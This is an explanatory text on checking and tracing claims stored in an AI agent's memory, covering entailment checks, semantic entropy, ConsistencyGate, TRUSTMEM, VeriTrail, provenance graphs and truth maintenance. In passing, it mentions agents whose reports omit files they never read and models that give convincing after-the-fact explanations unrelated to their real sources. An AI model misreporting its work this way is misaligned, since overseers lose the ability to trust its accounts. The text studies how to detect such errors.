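A passage *entails* a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Checkers usually decide whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the venue's email gives the capacity with chairs in rows, and the organiser's only message about food is a question about the cost of vegetarian catering.

| Step | C1 | C4 |
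|---|---|---|
| Claim after splitting | The hall seats 120 with chairs in rows. | The organiser wants vegetarian catering. |
| Closest passage | "The hall seats 120 in rows." | "What would vegetarian catering cost?" |
| Verdict | Entailed | Neither entailed nor contradicted |
| Decision | Accept, with a link to the email | Mark as a guess, or reject |

The weaker claim that the organiser has *asked about* vegetarian catering would pass, so the assistant could store that instead of C4. If it keeps C4 as a proposed claim, no later step may turn it into a finding without new evidence.

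An entailment check won't catch every lost qualifier. If the splitter had dropped "in rows", the email would still support "the hall can seat 120", and a later reader might book a dinner at round tables for 110 people. The John Smith claim has the same problem, since it follows from the original sentence. The splitter therefore has to preserve the qualifiers, because a checker that is given only the shortened claim can't detect that one is missing.

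A verdict of "neither" can also mean that the search missed the right passage. C3, that the hall can seat everyone who has registered, depends on both the email and the registration export, so it would fail a check against either one alone.

A system can also check a new claim against the record it already holds. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, which compares each new claim with the most closely related stored entries. If a model finds a conflict, the system updates the old entry, rejects the new claim or flags both for a person. It also holds back values with a confidence score below 0.6 and asks the user about them. The researchers planted 50 errors in guidelines on high blood pressure, such as a target of 160/100 instead of 130/80. MOSAIC caught 33 of them, while the best of six other systems caught 7. The other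 systems ran on GPT-4o, an older model, which may account for some of the difference. In about 60% of MOSAIC's misses, the conflicting entry was outside the part of the record it searched.

This kind of check would not stop C4, because nothing in the record contradicts it. It could also reject a correct claim if the record is wrong, for example when a new message gives the refitted hall's capacity as 100 but the record still shows 120.

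### Agreement between repeated answers

Some claims have no source passage, such as those a model generates from its training alone. A checker can still sample several answers to the same question and see whether they agree. If the model is guessing, its answers will often vary.

Comparing the wording directly doesn't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore grouped answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, given the question. *Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread over these groups:

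SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The sum runs over the groups, and P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c. The full method calculates P(c) from the probabilities the model gives to its answers. A simpler version estimates P(c) as the share of sampled answers in group c, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well.

Suppose we ask a model ten times what catering the organiser wants. Five answers are "vegetarian", three are "no preference" and two are "a meat buffet". The entropy is

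−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The entropy would range from 0 if all ten answers agreed to ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. A checker could hold back any claim whose entropy exceeds a chosen limit, which would probably stop C4.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.79 and entropy based on wording scored 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. For paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues first split the text into claims, then wrote questions that each claim would answer and sampled new answers to those questions. The method sometimes grouped answers by meaning incorrectly. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", it separated them and counted the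 model as uncertain.

The method detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. If the conference is about animal welfare, the model may answer "vegetarian" all ten times. All the answers then fall in one group, so P(c) = 1 and the entropy is 0, the same as for a fact the model consistently answers correctly. C4 would pass with the best possible score even though nobody had checked it with the organiser.

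Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this blind spot is in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's main answer. On these errors, semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. A score below 0.5 means that wrong answers tended to look more certain than right ones. In larger models, self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so, while other errors were much rarer. The models tested were small and medium-sized ones from 2024, but if the trend has continued, checking for agreement between samples will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

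### ConsistencyGate

Some admission checks estimate how useful a memory is likely to be. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026), for example, proposes scoring candidate memories on several criteria before they enter long-term memory. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, object that usefulness scores can't separate true claims from false ones. If a text gives Alice's graduation year as 2012, a note that gives it as 2015 is just as novel, recent and relevant as the correct note.

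Their check, ConsistencyGate, gives a model the claim and the source text and asks it to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the text supports the claim, without using outside knowledge. It repeats this K times and admits the claim if the average rating is at least τ. Zhang and Li recommend K = 5 and τ = 0.7. If C4 were rated 0.5, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the average would be 0.46 and the gate would reject the claim.

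Despite its name, the rule tests support rather than agreement, since it would also reject a claim that received five identical ratings of 0.6. On the synthetic test described below, asking the question ten times instead of once raised the share of admitted claims that were correct by at most about one percentage point. Most of the benefit apparently comes from showing the model the source.

Zhang and Li use two main measures:

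contamination = incorrect claims stored / all claims stored

admission recall = correct claims stored / all correct claims proposed

"Correct" here means correct according to the source. They built three test sets, in each of which half of the proposed claims are false:

- **MemContam** is synthetic. It has 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims about five short texts, including a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log.
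- **LoCoMo-Contam** has 50 pairs of claims from ten long conversations. The false version changes one detail, for example replacing "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" with Germany.
- **MSC-Contam** has 41 such pairs from 20 shorter conversations, based on personal details that the speakers state directly.

The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Model | LoCoMo-Contam: true claims admitted (of 50) | False claims admitted (of 50) | MSC-Contam: true claims admitted (of 41) | False claims admitted (of 41) | MemContam: contamination |
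|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 15 | 38 | 22 | 1.2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 30 | 7 | 38 | 14 | 3.4% |
| Llama4-Scout | 26 | 11 | 39 | 26 | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34 | 8 | 38 | 18 | 0.2% |

(Gemma and Scout used a threshold that rises as memory fills up. With a fixed threshold of 0.7, Scout's contamination on MemContam was only 0.3%.)

On the synthetic set, every model admitted all the true claims and most admitted very few false ones. Zhang and Li warn that this is an upper bound on performance in use. The texts are short and clear, and some false claims are easy to spot, such as those that end with "which is incorrect". A Qwen model generated the test, so the Qwen checker was also judging text from its own model family.

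The real conversations were much harder. With Qwen, contamination fell from 50% to 34.1% on LoCoMo-Contam and to 36.7% on MSC-Contam, where the gate still admitted more than half of the false claims. Zhang and Li made the test easier by putting the true version of each fact into memory first, so the gate could compare Germany with Sweden. In practice, the memory will often contain nothing on the subject of a false claim. However, some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the test. For example, the gate admitted the "false" claim that Melanie is into pottery, but the memory did list pottery among her hobbies.

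A faster version of the gate uses the model's probability of answering "yes" to a single question. With Qwen, it took about 28 milliseconds per claim instead of 342. It let through no false claims on MemContam, but contamination on LoCoMo-Contam was 40.0%, worse than with the five ratings.

### The cost of rejecting true claims

On LoCoMo-Contam, the gate with Qwen rejected 21 of the 50 true claims (42%). Many of the rejected claims stated facts that were implicit or spread over several turns of conversation. For example, the gate gave a score of 0 to the true claim that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because the fact was part of a longer entry about something else.

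How much this matters depends on how many of the proposed claims are false. In the tests half were, but a careful writer would propose fewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed claims are false, and the gate admits 58% of true claims and 30% of false ones, as Qwen did on LoCoMo-Contam. The record then contains 551 true claims and 15 false ones. Contamination falls from 5% to 2.7%, but the gate has rejected 399 true claims to keep out 35 false ones. That is worthwhile only if storing a false claim is at least 11 times as harmful as losing a true one. With the rates from MSC-Contam, where speakers state the facts directly, the gate would reject about 70 true claims to keep out 23 false ones, a ratio of three to one.

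Some lost claims don't matter, though. When Zhang and Li ran the gate on the original LoCoMo conversations, without planted errors, the score for answering questions from memory fell only slightly with Qwen, from 0.271 to 0.267, but further with Llama4-Scout, from 0.239 to 0.202.

A system can reduce this drawback by storing doubtful claims as proposed instead of deleting them. If the claim that the hall has wheelchair access fails the check because the venue mentioned it only indirectly, a proposed entry reminds the assistant to ask. If the claim were deleted, the organiser might rule the hall out. This works only if later steps treat proposed entries differently from accepted ones and someone eventually settles them. Otherwise the record fills up with guesses, which the check was meant to prevent.

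### Training a model to write better records

A gate checks only the claims that the writer proposes, so it can't detect that the writer left out the hall's capacity or deleted a correct entry. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the whole update and uses the results to train the model that writes the record.

The model reads a long text in chunks, and after each chunk it can add, revise or delete entries. A second model, the verifier, then examines the chunk, the changes and the affected entries. It checks whether the update kept the important information from the chunk (coverage), left valid older entries intact (preservation) and added only what the evidence supports (faithfulness). The verifier combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

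During reinforcement learning, the writer makes eight attempts at each text. Its reward depends mainly on whether the final record helps answer questions and whether its editing commands work, and to a lesser extent on the verifier's score. Yang and colleagues also pair the best and worst updates for the same chunk, if the two scores differ by at least 0.15, and train the writer to prefer the better one. This avoids relying on the exact scores, which may be poorly calibrated. With the verifier's score in the reward, the trained model averaged 66.3 points on a set of memory tasks, compared with 58.7 without it.

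Yang and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini judge the updates on 463 texts that they had not used for training.

| Error | Share of updates with a major error | Reduction compared with the best other system |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8.08% | 40.1% |
| Corruption of a fact | 0.14% | 79.1% |
| Hallucination | 0.01% | 50.0% |

The omission rate is the most informative of the three. A hallucination rate of 0.01% is one update in 10,000, so halving the rate removes at most one error in that many updates. If the judge overlooked even a few errors, the result would change completely. The judge also ignored errors that it considered minor. One entry that Yang and colleagues present as a success puts an Australian air base "near Edinburgh, South Australia", although the source text gave only its distance from Adelaide.

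The judge's three types of error also closely match the verifier's three questions, so the writer had been prepared for this test and the other systems had not. On HaluMem, the benchmark with labelled facts described earlier, the same model stored 56.7% of the facts, and 67.8% of what it stored was accurate. That is a better balance than most of the systems Yang and colleagues compared it with, but far from an error rate of 0.01%. The measures differ, since HaluMem assesses individual memories and the judge looked only for major errors in each update. Even so, the low rates in the table should not be read as the share of false entries in the record.

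### When the checker shares the writer's errors

Most of these checks rely on a language model, which may make the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose a writer proposes 50 false claims and a checker misses 10% of them at random, so 5 get through. If the checker instead shares the writer's mistake on 10 of the 50, all 10 pass, along with 4 of the other 40, for a total of 14. Running the checker again would catch most of the 4 but none of the 10.

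The risk is most obvious when the same model writes a claim and checks it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write something with a given property, then asked the same model whether its text had that property. Some models agreed with themselves far more often than others, and on medical questions these more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had identified. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is correct.

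Checking a claim with a different model helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. Models acting as judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and so overrated weaker models. Changing the type of checker may not solve this either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of judge, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one judge of that kind.

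Other results are more encouraging because the models shared relatively few errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

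These findings are compatible because the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, and both are wrong on 8%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of that 8%, they share an error on 4.8% of all questions, which is about a quarter of each model's errors. A second model would then have a chance of catching the other three quarters of the first model's errors.

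A more capable second model seems to help most. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-7B to find its self-consistent errors, and it scored 0.825. Adding signals from Llama-3.1-70B raised the score to 0.879, while using a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model instead raised it to 0.869, so most of the gain seems to come from size.

The checker's evidence matters more than the choice of model. In the experiment on pairs of similar scientists described earlier, only the checker with both scientists' profiles was reliable. A checker given the venue's email can still misread "120 in rows", but it doesn't have to rely on the writer's assumptions about how many people such a hall usually seats. Some checks need no language model. A few lines of code can count the registrations for C2 and compare the two numbers for C3, and the assistant can settle C4 by asking the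 organiser.

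## Recording where each claim came from

The admission check accepted C1 because the venue's email states the hall's capacity. If the assistant stores only the sentence "The hall seats 120 with chairs in rows", nobody can repeat that check later or tell which claims to recheck when the venue corrects its figure. The record therefore also has to keep each claim's provenance.

### Sources, steps and claims as a graph

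Provenance is easiest to store as a graph, a set of nodes joined by links. The standard vocabulary for such graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types of node. An *entity* is a thing with fixed content, such as an email or a claim. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as counting the rows in a file. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program that is responsible for an entity or activity.

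In this vocabulary, the graph for C1 to C3 looks like this:

```
C1                   wasGeneratedBy  extract-capacity
extract-capacity     used            venue-email
C2                   wasGeneratedBy  count-registrations
count-registrations  used            registration-export
C3                   wasGeneratedBy  compare-numbers
compare-numbers      used            C1
compare-numbers      used            C2
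```

The links point from each result back to its inputs. A program that starts at C3 can follow them through C1 and C2 to the email and the export, where the graph ends. Because an entity's content is fixed, next week's export will be a new entity, and C2 will stay linked to the old one.

The graph gives the structure, and each entry also needs some details of its own.

| Field | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
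| Claim | The hall seats 120 with chairs in rows. | 85 people had registered by noon on 2 March. | The hall can seat everyone who had registered by then. |
| Source passage | "The hall seats 120 in rows", venue's email | All rows of the export | C1 and C2 |
| Author of the source | The venue | The registration system | – |
| Writer of the claim | The assistant, with its model version | A counting script | A comparison script |
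| Time of observation | 27 February | 2 March, noon | As for C1 and C2 |
| Time of storage | 4 March | 4 March | 4 March |
| Transformation | Rewording | Count | Comparison of two numbers |

The two times keep C2 from looking two days newer than it is. The transformation shows readers how to check the step, since a count can be rerun exactly but a model's rewording needs a second reading. He and Yu also give each claim a validity period and a list of who may see it.

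A graph like this records what went into a step, but not whether those inputs support the result. For example, C4's link to the organiser's message about catering costs would be genuine even though the message doesn't support the claim. Someone still has to check the content at each link.

### Tracing a claim through many steps

C3 is only two steps from its sources, but a claim in an automated report can be much further away. For example, GraphRAG, a Microsoft method for answering questions about large document collections, produces an answer in several steps, each of which can introduce an error. A language model extracts people, organisations and relationships from each passage, summarises them, writes reports on groups of related items, drafts partial answers from the reports, and combines the drafts into a final answer.

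Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, a Microsoft paper accepted at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describe a way to check such answers. It requires the system to have saved every intermediate text, along with a record of which texts were inputs to which. VeriTrail then works backwards from the final answer:

1. It splits the answer into claims, using the Claimify method described earlier, and traces each claim separately.
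2. It takes the texts that were direct inputs to the answer and numbers their sentences. A model lists the numbers of all sentences that strongly suggest that the claim is true or false, and summarises them. A program discards any number that doesn't exist.
3. A model decides whether the claim is fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive. If step 2 found no sentences, the verdict is "not fully supported".
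4. VeriTrail moves back to earlier texts and repeats steps 2 and 3. After a verdict of "fully supported" or "inconclusive", it checks only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it checks the inputs of every text it has just examined, in case the model overlooked something.
5. It stops when the evidence has led back to the original sources, when no texts remain, or after a chosen number of consecutive "not fully supported" verdicts.

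Microsoft's web article *VeriTrail* gives an example in which GraphRAG's answer included the claim that there had been legislative efforts to address the high cost of diabetes supplies in the US. The VeriTrail method traced this claim through a partial answer, a group report and an extracted description to a news article that quoted someone on a bill to cap insulin prices in North Carolina. It gave the verdict "fully supported" at every step. That seems generous, but the trail lets a reader see that the broad claim rests on one bill in one state.

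Another claim was that problems with repairing electric-car batteries contribute to slow car sales in China. The closest match in the partial answers was that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, with no mention of China. VeriTrail gave two verdicts of "not fully supported" in a row and stopped. Since none of the texts it had checked supported the claim, it identified the final answer as the stage where the error was introduced.

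Errors can also enter earlier. Suppose the conference assistant turns emails into meeting notes, the notes into weekly summaries, and the summaries into a report that mentions a discount from the venue. If a weekly summary mentions the discount but the notes it was based on do not, the model probably introduced the error when it wrote the summary. VeriTrail applies this rule by tracing a claim back from the final output to the last step where it is still fully supported, and attributing the error to the texts that supplied the evidence at that step.

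### How well tracing works, and what it costs

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two sets of long documents. The first was 22 novels, which models had summarised by summarising short sections and then summarising those summaries. Human checkers found that 14% of the 734 claims in the final summaries were not fully supported. The second was 1,479 news articles, which GraphRAG had used to answer 20 questions. Of the 560 claims in its answers, 26% were not fully supported. The graphs contained an average of 71 texts per novel and 114,368 per news question.

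The other methods compared each claim directly with the source. One retrieved the 15 passages most similar to the claim and had GPT-4o judge them. Three used smaller models trained to detect entailment, and two gave a model with a long context window the whole source, or as much of it as would fit. In the table, "caught" is the share of unsupported claims that a method flagged, and "correct flags" is the share of flagged claims that were unsupported.

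| Method | Novels: caught | Novels: correct flags | News: caught | News: correct flags | Cost per claim (novels / news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after 1 negative verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% | $0.90 / $1.22 |
| VeriTrail, stops after 3 | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% | $1.20 / $2.12 |
| Retrieval with GPT-4o | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% | $0.12 / $0.04 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 60.4% | 29.9% | 43.3% | 75.3% | – |
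| AlignScore | 61.5% | 26.8% | 55.1% | 37.6% | – |
| INFUSE | 82.3% | 17.0% | 100.0% | 24.6% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, whole source | 31.2% | 33.7% | 70.1% | 29.4% | $0.38 / $3.37 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, whole source | 17.7% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 60.7% | $0.06 / $0.54 |

Stopping at the first negative verdict catches almost nine in ten unsupported claims, but around half of the flags are false alarms. Waiting for three negative verdicts makes the flags much more reliable but misses more unsupported claims. On the news questions, the three-verdict rule caught slightly fewer unsupported claims than plain retrieval, with far fewer false alarms. INFUSE caught all of them there only because it flagged nearly every claim. Some of the apparent mistakes may be labeling errors, since the annotators of the news claims agreed only moderately with one another.

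GraphRAG's answers contained 28 claims on average, so checking an answer with even the quicker version of VeriTrail cost about $34 with GPT-4o. Human checking cost $2.41 per claim. With the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriTrail cost 9 to 14 cents per claim and still outperformed the other methods.

Tracing accounts for only part of the improvement in detection. When Metropolitansky and Larson replaced the model that selects evidence with a simple similarity search, most of the advantage on the novels disappeared. On the news questions, tracing and careful selection both helped. The remaining mistakes were often ordinary misreadings. In one, the model accepted a claim that Harry was a character's husband, when the evidence showed only that she was eager to see him again.

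Tracing is useful mainly because it can show developers which step to fix. VeriTrail traced 41% of the errors it correctly caught in the news answers to the group reports, and 47% of those in the novel summaries to the middle layer of summaries. Different versions of VeriTrail gave similar distributions, but Metropolitansky and Larson did not compare these locations with human judgements, so the versions could all be wrong in the same way.

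### Looking for evidence afterwards

VeriTrail needs a complete set of intermediate texts. Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *ProvenanceTrace*, propose a system for companies that searches whatever records are available for evidence. It has three layers:

- **Data:** a store of documents, tool outputs, reasoning steps and agents' logs, all in one format.
- **Index and retrieval:** a search that uses names and keywords from the question and the answer to find candidate passages, then ranks them.
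- **Claim verification:** a check that splits the answer into claims and compares each one with the passages. Financial figures get a stricter check of value, unit and scale, so that 4.2 million cannot pass for 4.2 billion.

Saxena and colleagues at the AI company Domyn tried it on two tasks. In the first, eight agents gathered market information and gave investment advice. In the second, a model answered general questions, such as when World War II began, with Wikipedia as the reference.

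| | Financial advice | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 840 | 723 |
| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Supporting passage among the top five | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Claims judged supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

Saxena and colleagues attribute the lower score for general claims largely to the search, which often returned passages that were only partly relevant, so the 30.4% of these claims without support should not be read as the model's error rate. Much of the evidence behind the higher financial score came from the agents' own data and logs. If one agent invented a figure and another repeated it, the first agent's log could count as support for the second agent's claim. Saxena and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept. They did not compare it with another method, and they used a Domyn model as the judge.

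Unlike tracing, searching afterwards can also find evidence that supports a claim but isn't where the claim came from. If the assistant had guessed that the hall seats 120, a later search might find the venue's email and link the claim to it. The email would support the claim, but the link would wrongly record it as the claim's source.

### Three copies of one source

Suppose the venue announces in a press release that its refitted hall seats 150. Three news sites repeat the figure, and the assistant stores a note from each. A program that only counts notes would treat these as three separate sources, which is the false corroboration mentioned earlier. A program can avoid this error by following the links back from each note to the one press release.

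He and Yu give a formal test. Let R(u) be the set of original sources that a program reaches by following the links back from claim u, counting only sources that the system's rules recognise. Two claims u and v are independent if and only if

R(u) ≠ ∅, R(v) ≠ ∅ and R(u) ∩ R(v) = ∅

Two claims are independent if each has at least one recognised source and they have none in common. The three notes are not independent because they all trace back to the same press release. C1 and C2 are independent, since one comes from the email and the other from the export, but C3 is not independent of either. Requiring each claim to have a recognised source stops a claim without one from counting as a second opinion.

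*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies examined came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication, and some reproduced press releases.

They also tested whether language models account for copying. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, first with one news report that stated the claim and then with three identical reports from different outlets. A further version added a note that the three were reprints of one story.

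| Judge | Accepted after one report | After three copies | After three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models were far more likely to accept a claim after seeing copies, and the note made little difference to them. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note every time, but without it accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording. Newer models may well make this mistake less often, but it seems safer for software to merge the copies before a model sees them than to rely on the model to discount them. When Metales and colleagues did this in a test with real news articles, phi4 accepted 9% of the copied false claims, down from around 60%. Merging also made the two models in that test accept fewer true claims,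 by 2.4 and 10 percentage points.

Without recorded links, software has to recognise copies by their text. The detector that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. Copying by an assistant that rewrites everything it reads will therefore go undetected unless the assistant records the source of each note as it goes.

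The overlap test is strict, since two long reports that share one source out of ten fail it. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) discusses a graded alternative, which multiplies the weight of each of m related reports by

κ = 1 / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

where ρ measures how strongly the reports depend on one another, from 0 to 1. Three reports then count as 3κ sources, which is one source if ρ = 1, one and a half if ρ = 0.5, and three if ρ = 0. The formula is exact only under a simple statistical model in which all the reports are equally reliable and equally correlated, and someone has to estimate ρ.

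In other cases the overlap test is too lenient, because two agents may read different documents and misread them in the same way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may provide much less independent information than the number of messages suggests. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that checks for shared authors, model families and upstream sources before it lets one claim strengthen another. The system correctly withheld the upgrade in all eight cases designed to test this, but the paper describes its main experiment as a test of the mechanics, not of whether the sources were independent. A graph also can't reveal a connection that nobody recorded, such as two journalists who spoke to the same misinformed manager.

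### Citations that a model writes

Many systems ask the model to name its sources, but the model can get a citation such as "venue's email, 27 February" wrong, just like any other claim it generates. If the software that passes the email to the model records the source instead, the model can't invent it. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, therefore argue that systems should store the source of each claim separately from the text, as structured data that a program can check.

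In their experiments, four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters) generated invented citations with higher confidence than real ones. It is easier to produce a plausible surname and year than to recall the details of an actual publication. A detector that looks for uncertainty would therefore flag the real citations first. Mason and Anand instead used a program to check whether each cited source existed.

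Such a lookup matters less for the newest models, which rarely invent references. It also misses the more common failure in the HalluHard tests, where the source is real but does not support the claim. A link recorded by the system has the same weakness. C4's link to the organiser's message shows only that the model received the message, so a checker still has to compare the message with the claim.

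VeriTrail's numbered sentences are a useful compromise because the model chooses which sentences count as evidence while the software supplies their text. The model can't make up a sentence, though it can still pick an irrelevant one, and the person checking reads a few sentences instead of a whole document.

### What an untampered log can miss

All of this depends on the records. Cryptography can make them hard to alter unnoticed, but in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) points out that each protective measure proves less than people tend to assume.

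| Measure | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash (a short code computed from a file's content) | The stored email has not changed since the system computed the code. | Whether the email is right |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed the record. | Whether the signer was honest |
| External timestamp | The record existed by a certain time. | Exactly when the event took place |
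| Log entry | The event passed through the logging software. | Whether other events bypassed it |

The last row is the hardest to handle. Suppose the venue has sent 12 emails but the assistant's log contains only 11, all with valid hashes. The missing email could be the one that corrects the capacity to 100. Checking the hashes would not reveal that it is missing, because a hash only shows whether a recorded email has been changed.

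Brömme proposes measuring coverage as

C = M / N

where N is the number of events that should be in the log and M is the number of those that are. Here C is 11/12, or 92%. The important requirement is that N comes from somewhere else, such as the mail server's delivery records. If the assistant calculated N from its own log, the missing email would be absent from N as well, and C would be 11/11, or 100%. Smyth and colleagues could detect unread files in their tests of agents' reports for the same reason: they knew which files each agent was supposed to read. Even a coverage of 100% leaves out events that nobody expected, such as a phone call from the venue.

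A complete log can also contain false entries. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) studies records of decisions that give a disputed claim a status, such as moving it from "proposed" to "accepted". A good record lets a later reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. To test how much of this software can enforce, Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect. A standard format check rejected every version with a missing required field and none of the others. It even accepted a record whose claim, rule and limits were all blank.

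Software can therefore require C1's entry to have a source passage, but someone must read the passage to judge whether it is specific enough, and only evidence from outside the record can show that the entry is true. Brandes also recommends writing the record when the decision is made, because a reader cannot tell reasons supplied later from a rationalisation. So an assistant should save its sources when it stores a claim. A model asked weeks later why it wrote "120" may produce a convincing explanation unrelated to where the number came from.

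## Revising claims when the evidence changes

A provenance graph leads from C3 back to the venue's email. When the venue corrects its figure, a program has to follow the same links forwards, from the email to every claim that depends on it, and check which of those claims are still supported.

### Truth maintenance

Researchers first worked on this problem in the 1970s, for programs that reasoned by explicit rules. These programs had to act on assumptions and change their conclusions when an assumption turned out to be wrong. Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) describes a subsystem that does this by recording the reasons for each belief. According to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990), it grew out of Doyle's master's thesis at MIT, which presented truth maintenance as an independent module that could serve many kinds of program. A problem solver draws the inferences, and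 the truth maintenance system records them. In today's designs, a language model usually draws the inferences and ordinary code records them.

In Doyle's system, every belief is a node and every reason is a *justification*, a list of other nodes that together support the belief. A node is labelled IN if at least one of its justifications currently holds and OUT otherwise. Each node also keeps a list of the justifications it appears in, so the program can trace a change forwards without searching the whole record (Temple University, *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*). If the program reaches a contradiction, it follows the reasons back to the assumptions that caused it and gives one of them up. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) calls this dependency-directed backtracking.

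A justification can also require that some belief be *absent*. For example, a program may conclude that the hall is free on 5 June because the record contains no booking for that day. If a booking is added, the program withdraws the conclusion. This is convenient but safe only if the record is complete.

The system in *An assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) instead stores, for each belief, the smallest sets of starting assumptions from which the belief follows. To check a belief, a program compares these sets with the assumptions it currently accepts. Nothing needs relabelling when the evidence changes, because the program looks up the answer under different assumptions. De Kleer writes that "most backtracking (and all retraction) is avoided". The program can also keep "the hall seats 120" and "the hall seats 80" side by side and work out what follows from each.

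The drawback of an assumption-based system is the number of sets of assumptions it may have to store. Suppose a conclusion needs ten intermediate claims, each of which follows from either of two assumptions of its own. Doyle's system stores 21 justifications, two for each intermediate claim and one for the conclusion. An assumption-based system stores 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets for the conclusion alone.

### Support sets in the conference record

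A *support set* is a group of premises that together suffice for a claim, much like one of Doyle's justifications. If 𝒮(c) is the collection of support sets for a claim c, then

c stands ⇔ there is a set S in 𝒮(c) of which every member stands

An original source, such as an email, stands unless someone withdraws or replaces it.

Suppose the venue writes on 6 March that its earlier figure was a mistake and the hall seats 80 in rows. The assistant stores this as a new claim, C5.

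| Claim | Support sets | Standing before | Standing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: The hall seats 120 in rows. | {email of 27 February} | Accepted | Superseded by C5 |
| C2: 85 people had registered by noon on 2 March. | {registration export} | Accepted | Accepted |
| C3: The hall can seat everyone who had registered by then. | {C1, C2} | Accepted | Retracted |
| C4: The organiser wants vegetarian catering. | None | Proposed | Proposed |
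| C5: The hall seats 80 in rows. | {email of 6 March} | – | Accepted |

C2 and C4 don't depend on C1, so the correction doesn't affect them. C5 supersedes C1 but must not automatically replace C1 in C3's support set, because 80 seats are too few for 85 people.

Retracting C3 means only that it has lost its support. In this case C3 is also false, but the program needs a new comparison to show that. If the venue had withdrawn its figure without giving another, C3 would have lost its support even though nothing contradicted it. Some theories of belief would let a program keep C3 until it conflicted with something else. Truth maintenance drops it immediately, which is safer for a record that later steps read as fact.

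Suppose the venue had also agreed to hold a larger hall in reserve, with 150 seats. A second hall can't support a claim about what the first one holds, so C3 would have to be about the venue as a whole. If the assistant had written "The *venue* can seat everyone who had registered by then", C3 would have two support sets: {C1, C2} and {R, C2}, where R is the claim that the venue is holding the larger hall. The correction breaks only the first set, so C3 remains accepted, though losing C2 would break both.

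A plain list of links from C3 to C1, C2 and R cannot represent this. A program that keeps C3 as long as *any* linked claim stands would keep it on the registration count alone, even with no hall available. A program that requires *all* of them to stand would retract C3 when the first hall's figure changes, even though the reserve hall would suffice.

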